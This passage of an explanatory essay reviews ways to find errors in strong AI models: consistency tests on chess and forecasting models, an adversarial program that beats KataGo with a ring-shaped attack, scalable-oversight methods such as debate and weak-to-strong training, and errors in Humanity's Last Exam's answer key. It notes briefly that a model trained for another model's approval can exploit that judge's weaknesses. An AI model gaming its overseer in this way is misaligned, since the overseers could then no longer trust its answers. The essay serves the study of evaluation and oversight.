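| Play Leela's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

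The first row looks worst partly because the researchers compared seven rotated or mirrored versions of each board and counted the largest difference. Even so, the rating changed by more than 0.5, half the distance between a draw and a win, on about 180 boards. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after the move it had recommended was played.

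Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random boards with boards that a program had bred to make the failures as large as possible, the share with a difference above 0.5 rose from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%. Large failures in a strong model are rare, so random testing can easily miss them.

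The researchers also asked two language models of the time to forecast events. The table shows how often the forecasts broke a rule by more than a set threshold:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
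| The chance that two events both happen is the same whichever comes first in the calculation | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated rules like the last one may continue to expose failures as models improve. But the last row used a stricter threshold. Suppose a model's answers imply a 20% chance that both events happen when calculated one way and 25% when calculated another. The researchers took the square root of the difference, which turns 0.05 into 0.22, so this 5-point gap counted as a serious violation. On the first rule, the sum of the two chances had to differ from 100% by more than 20 points. GPT-4 may therefore have been less inconsistent on the last rule than it appears in the table.

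Training a model to satisfy one rule may not help with the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, failures on the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on rewording and from 58.8% to 68.6% on the last rule. Each rise amounts to about five questions and could be due to chance, but neither result suggests an improvement.

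Legal decisions are harder to check because judges disagree about the right answer. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail. They then made some of the records worse, for example by changing a minor offence to a serious one. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on the worse one. These reversals are clearly wrong, even though lawyers may disagree about who deserves bail.

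In another test, a model used a list of facts to predict whether a country had violated someone's human rights. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the most influential fact reversed half of the model's "no violation" predictions. To find that fact, testers needed access to the model's internals, which outsiders testing a commercial product rarely have.

A model can pass all these tests and still be wrong. A forecaster that answers "50%" to every question about chances satisfies the first, second and fourth rules. In medicine, a model that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs would give the same answer for an X-ray, a brighter copy of it, and a second X-ray taken a minute later. Consistency tests find only errors that make a model's answers contradict each other, so they miss an error that affects every version of a question in the same way.

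### Search for a way to beat the model

In some fields, the rules determine the right answer. In Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, the best programs have been far stronger than any human for years, so no expert can reliably say whether a given move is good. But anyone can count the score at the end, so testers can train a second program to search for ways to beat the first.

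*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) did this with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo, could query it for its response to any position, and learned only from its own moves. It found a strategy that threatens a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, and KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the group. The strategy worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

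KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

| Defence | Against the attacks it was built for | Against a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Train on hand-made examples of the attack | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost up to 92% of games |
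| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | Lost only a few per cent of games | Lost 81% of games |
| Use a different type of neural network | Not built for a particular attack | Also lost to ring attacks |

The attacker that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the computing power that went into training its opponent. Deeper search made KataGo harder to beat, but one attacker still won 56% of games against a May 2024 version that searched 65,536 positions per move.

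Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Human players find all of them about equally easy to defend against, but each defended program had learned to handle only the versions it had encountered. An amateur who could never beat KataGo in a normal game can see the mistake once it is on the board. So experts who are weaker than a model can still recognise some of its failures if something else finds them.

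KataGo's ordinary results didn't reveal this weakness, much as a good overall AUC didn't reveal the problem with chest drains. But a Go opponent can deliberately steer the game towards the weakness. Patients don't choose their X-rays to fool a model, so this kind of weakness would matter less in a hospital than in a field where someone gains from a wrong answer, such as insurance claims. It also matters whenever developers train one model to win the approval of another, because training can find the second model's weaknesses just as the attacker found KataGo's.

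### Help a weaker judge

Most questions have neither a formal proof nor a final score. *Scalable oversight* means supervising models when correct answers are hard or impossible to obtain. Fluri and colleagues see their tests as a complement to methods in which people and capable models work together to reach trustworthy answers.

To test such a method, researchers need questions that experts can answer but the supervisors can't. Non-experts supervise the model, and researchers then check their results against the experts' answers. In an early example, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) by Bowman and colleagues, participants answered difficult exam and reading questions while chatting with a language model that was often wrong. They did better than both the model alone and people without it.

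This is encouraging because neither the people nor the model was reliable alone. People can reject an answer that contradicts something they know, or ask the model to explain a step that looks odd. But these checks fail when the model's mistake sounds right to anyone without the expertise. The experiment also needs expert answers, so researchers can only run it on questions where someone already outperforms the model.

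*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called *debate*, in which two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each model gains by exposing the weakest step in its opponent's case. A dispute about a long document might come down to whether one sentence appears on a particular page, which the judge can check without reading the rest. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute.

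Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using debating models that could read a story and judges who could not. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. However, the judges could have understood the story if they had been able to read it, so a debater could settle an argument with a quotation. Pointing to the faint edge of a collapsed lung wouldn't help a judge who doesn't know what a normal lung looks like.

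*Weak-to-strong training* uses a weaker model's answers to train a stronger one, in the hope that the stronger model will learn the task without copying the mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, which was released four years before GPT-4. They used a method that let GPT-4 disagree with the labels when it was confident, and it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method recovered much less of GPT-4's ability in predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer.

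Whether this works depends on the kind of mistake in the labels. If a tenth of the labels on a set of X-rays are wrong at random, a model can't predict which ones, so it does best by learning the real pattern. But if the labels are wrong whenever a patient has worn joints, the model can learn that rule as easily as any other, which is probably what happened with the limb X-ray model described earlier. Human supervisors also make systematic mistakes, so a model trained on their judgements could learn to repeat them.

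All three methods can train a model, but weaker judges are a poor way to measure one. Dorner and colleagues show that such a judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed, and they prove that it can rank models in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever it differs from its own, so it rejects five of A's correct answers and 15 of B's. A scores 95 and B scores 85, although B is the better model.

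In a test with real models, Dorner and colleagues had Llama-3-70B, which was right 79% of the time, grade the ten best models of July 2024. Its grades badly scrambled the ranking but didn't fully reverse it. Dorner and colleagues also calculate that, in the worst case, a judge must agree with the truth more than 99% of the time to reliably rank two models whose accuracy differs by two percentage points.

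### When the answer key is wrong

A model can also become more accurate than the expert-written answer key used to grade it. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that specialists in many fields wrote to test the strongest AI models. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created the exam and offered $500,000 in prizes for questions. They kept a question only if the leading models of the time failed to answer it correctly, and then put it through two rounds of expert review, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

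Rejecting questions that models can answer also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 of the sound questions. It also keeps nearly all 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21% before any expert sees them. If the models could answer only 10% of the sound questions, the share would barely rise, so the problem gets worse as the models used for filtering improve.

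Expert review should have caught these mistakes, but the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. The research organisation FutureHouse later compared the exam's biology and chemistry answers with published research, using both AI and human reviewers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of them were wrong or misleading. A model with perfect knowledge might therefore score only about 71% in those two subjects, and could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

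Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that by March 2025 the exam's makers had already removed errors that the public reported for a reward. They have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in independent testing. The other 32% could include faulty questions as well as mistakes by the model. Someone has to investigate each question where the model and the answer key disagree to find out which is wrong, just as a hospital has to look at the scans where a model and a written report differ.

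When a strong model's answer differs from the answer key, reviewers should suspect the key as much as the model. But if they recheck only the questions marked wrong, their corrections can only raise the model's score. They should also check a random sample of the questions marked right, because the key and the model may both have the same wrong answer on some of them.

### How far the comparison with medicine goes

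The argument for comparing stronger models with medical ones is that failures in both can be found without new expert labels. Most of the medical AI failures compared earlier were found this way, often because a hospital's name, a patient's age or a later diagnosis was already on record. Models' ability to recognise race in X-rays was found in the same way. KataGo's weakness became known because the rules of Go determine who won.

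If this pattern holds, people will learn a great deal about stronger models' errors in mathematics, software and games, and much less about their errors in business strategy or legal judgement. A lack of known failures in business or law would then be weak evidence that the models are reliable there. Success in mathematics would not add much evidence, because a proof checker can reject a bad proof before anyone relies on it, and no similar check filters out bad advice.

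One objection is that checking is usually easier than it is in radiology, where confirming that an X-ray shows a collapsed lung takes nearly the same work as finding it. In other fields, checking can be far easier than solving. Researchers had failed for decades to find the new way to multiply matrices, but several could reproduce it within weeks. If stronger models can give reasons that people can check, the gap between models and experts matters less. This argument is strong wherever an answer can come with a proof, a working program or a calculation, but weaker for predictions about individual people, where the reasons may be persuasive but prove little.

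Another objection is that AI can now do much of the auditing. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A human reviewer might have needed months. In medicine, a language model has picked out suspicious cues in chest X-rays without any labels for them. Experts could then spend their scarce time confirming problems instead of finding them.

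When an AI auditor reports an error in a proof, the report is useful because a mathematician can read the line and see whether the auditor is right. A report of no errors is harder to interpret. Auditors trained on similar data to the model they check are likely to miss the same errors, as the five models that checked a brain-bleed tool sometimes did, and adding more of these auditors won't fix that. AI auditing is therefore good for finding possible errors, but it can't replace a check that is independent of the models.

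A third difference is that medicine has biopsies, blood tests, cancer registries and death records, which can prove both a model and a doctor wrong. Many other fields have nothing comparable. If a company follows a model's advice to enter a new market and loses money, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had stayed out. A court that refuses bail never learns whether the suspect would have committed a crime if released. Failures went unnoticed for years in medicine despite its unusually good records, so they could go unnoticed for even longer in fields without such records.

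These objections matter more in some fields than in others. In mathematics, the comparison with medicine is too pessimistic, because a program can check a proof that no expert understands. The comparison may be too optimistic for business advice or bail decisions. People who use models in those fields could create some of the missing evidence, for example by recording the model's predictions for the next year and whether they came true.
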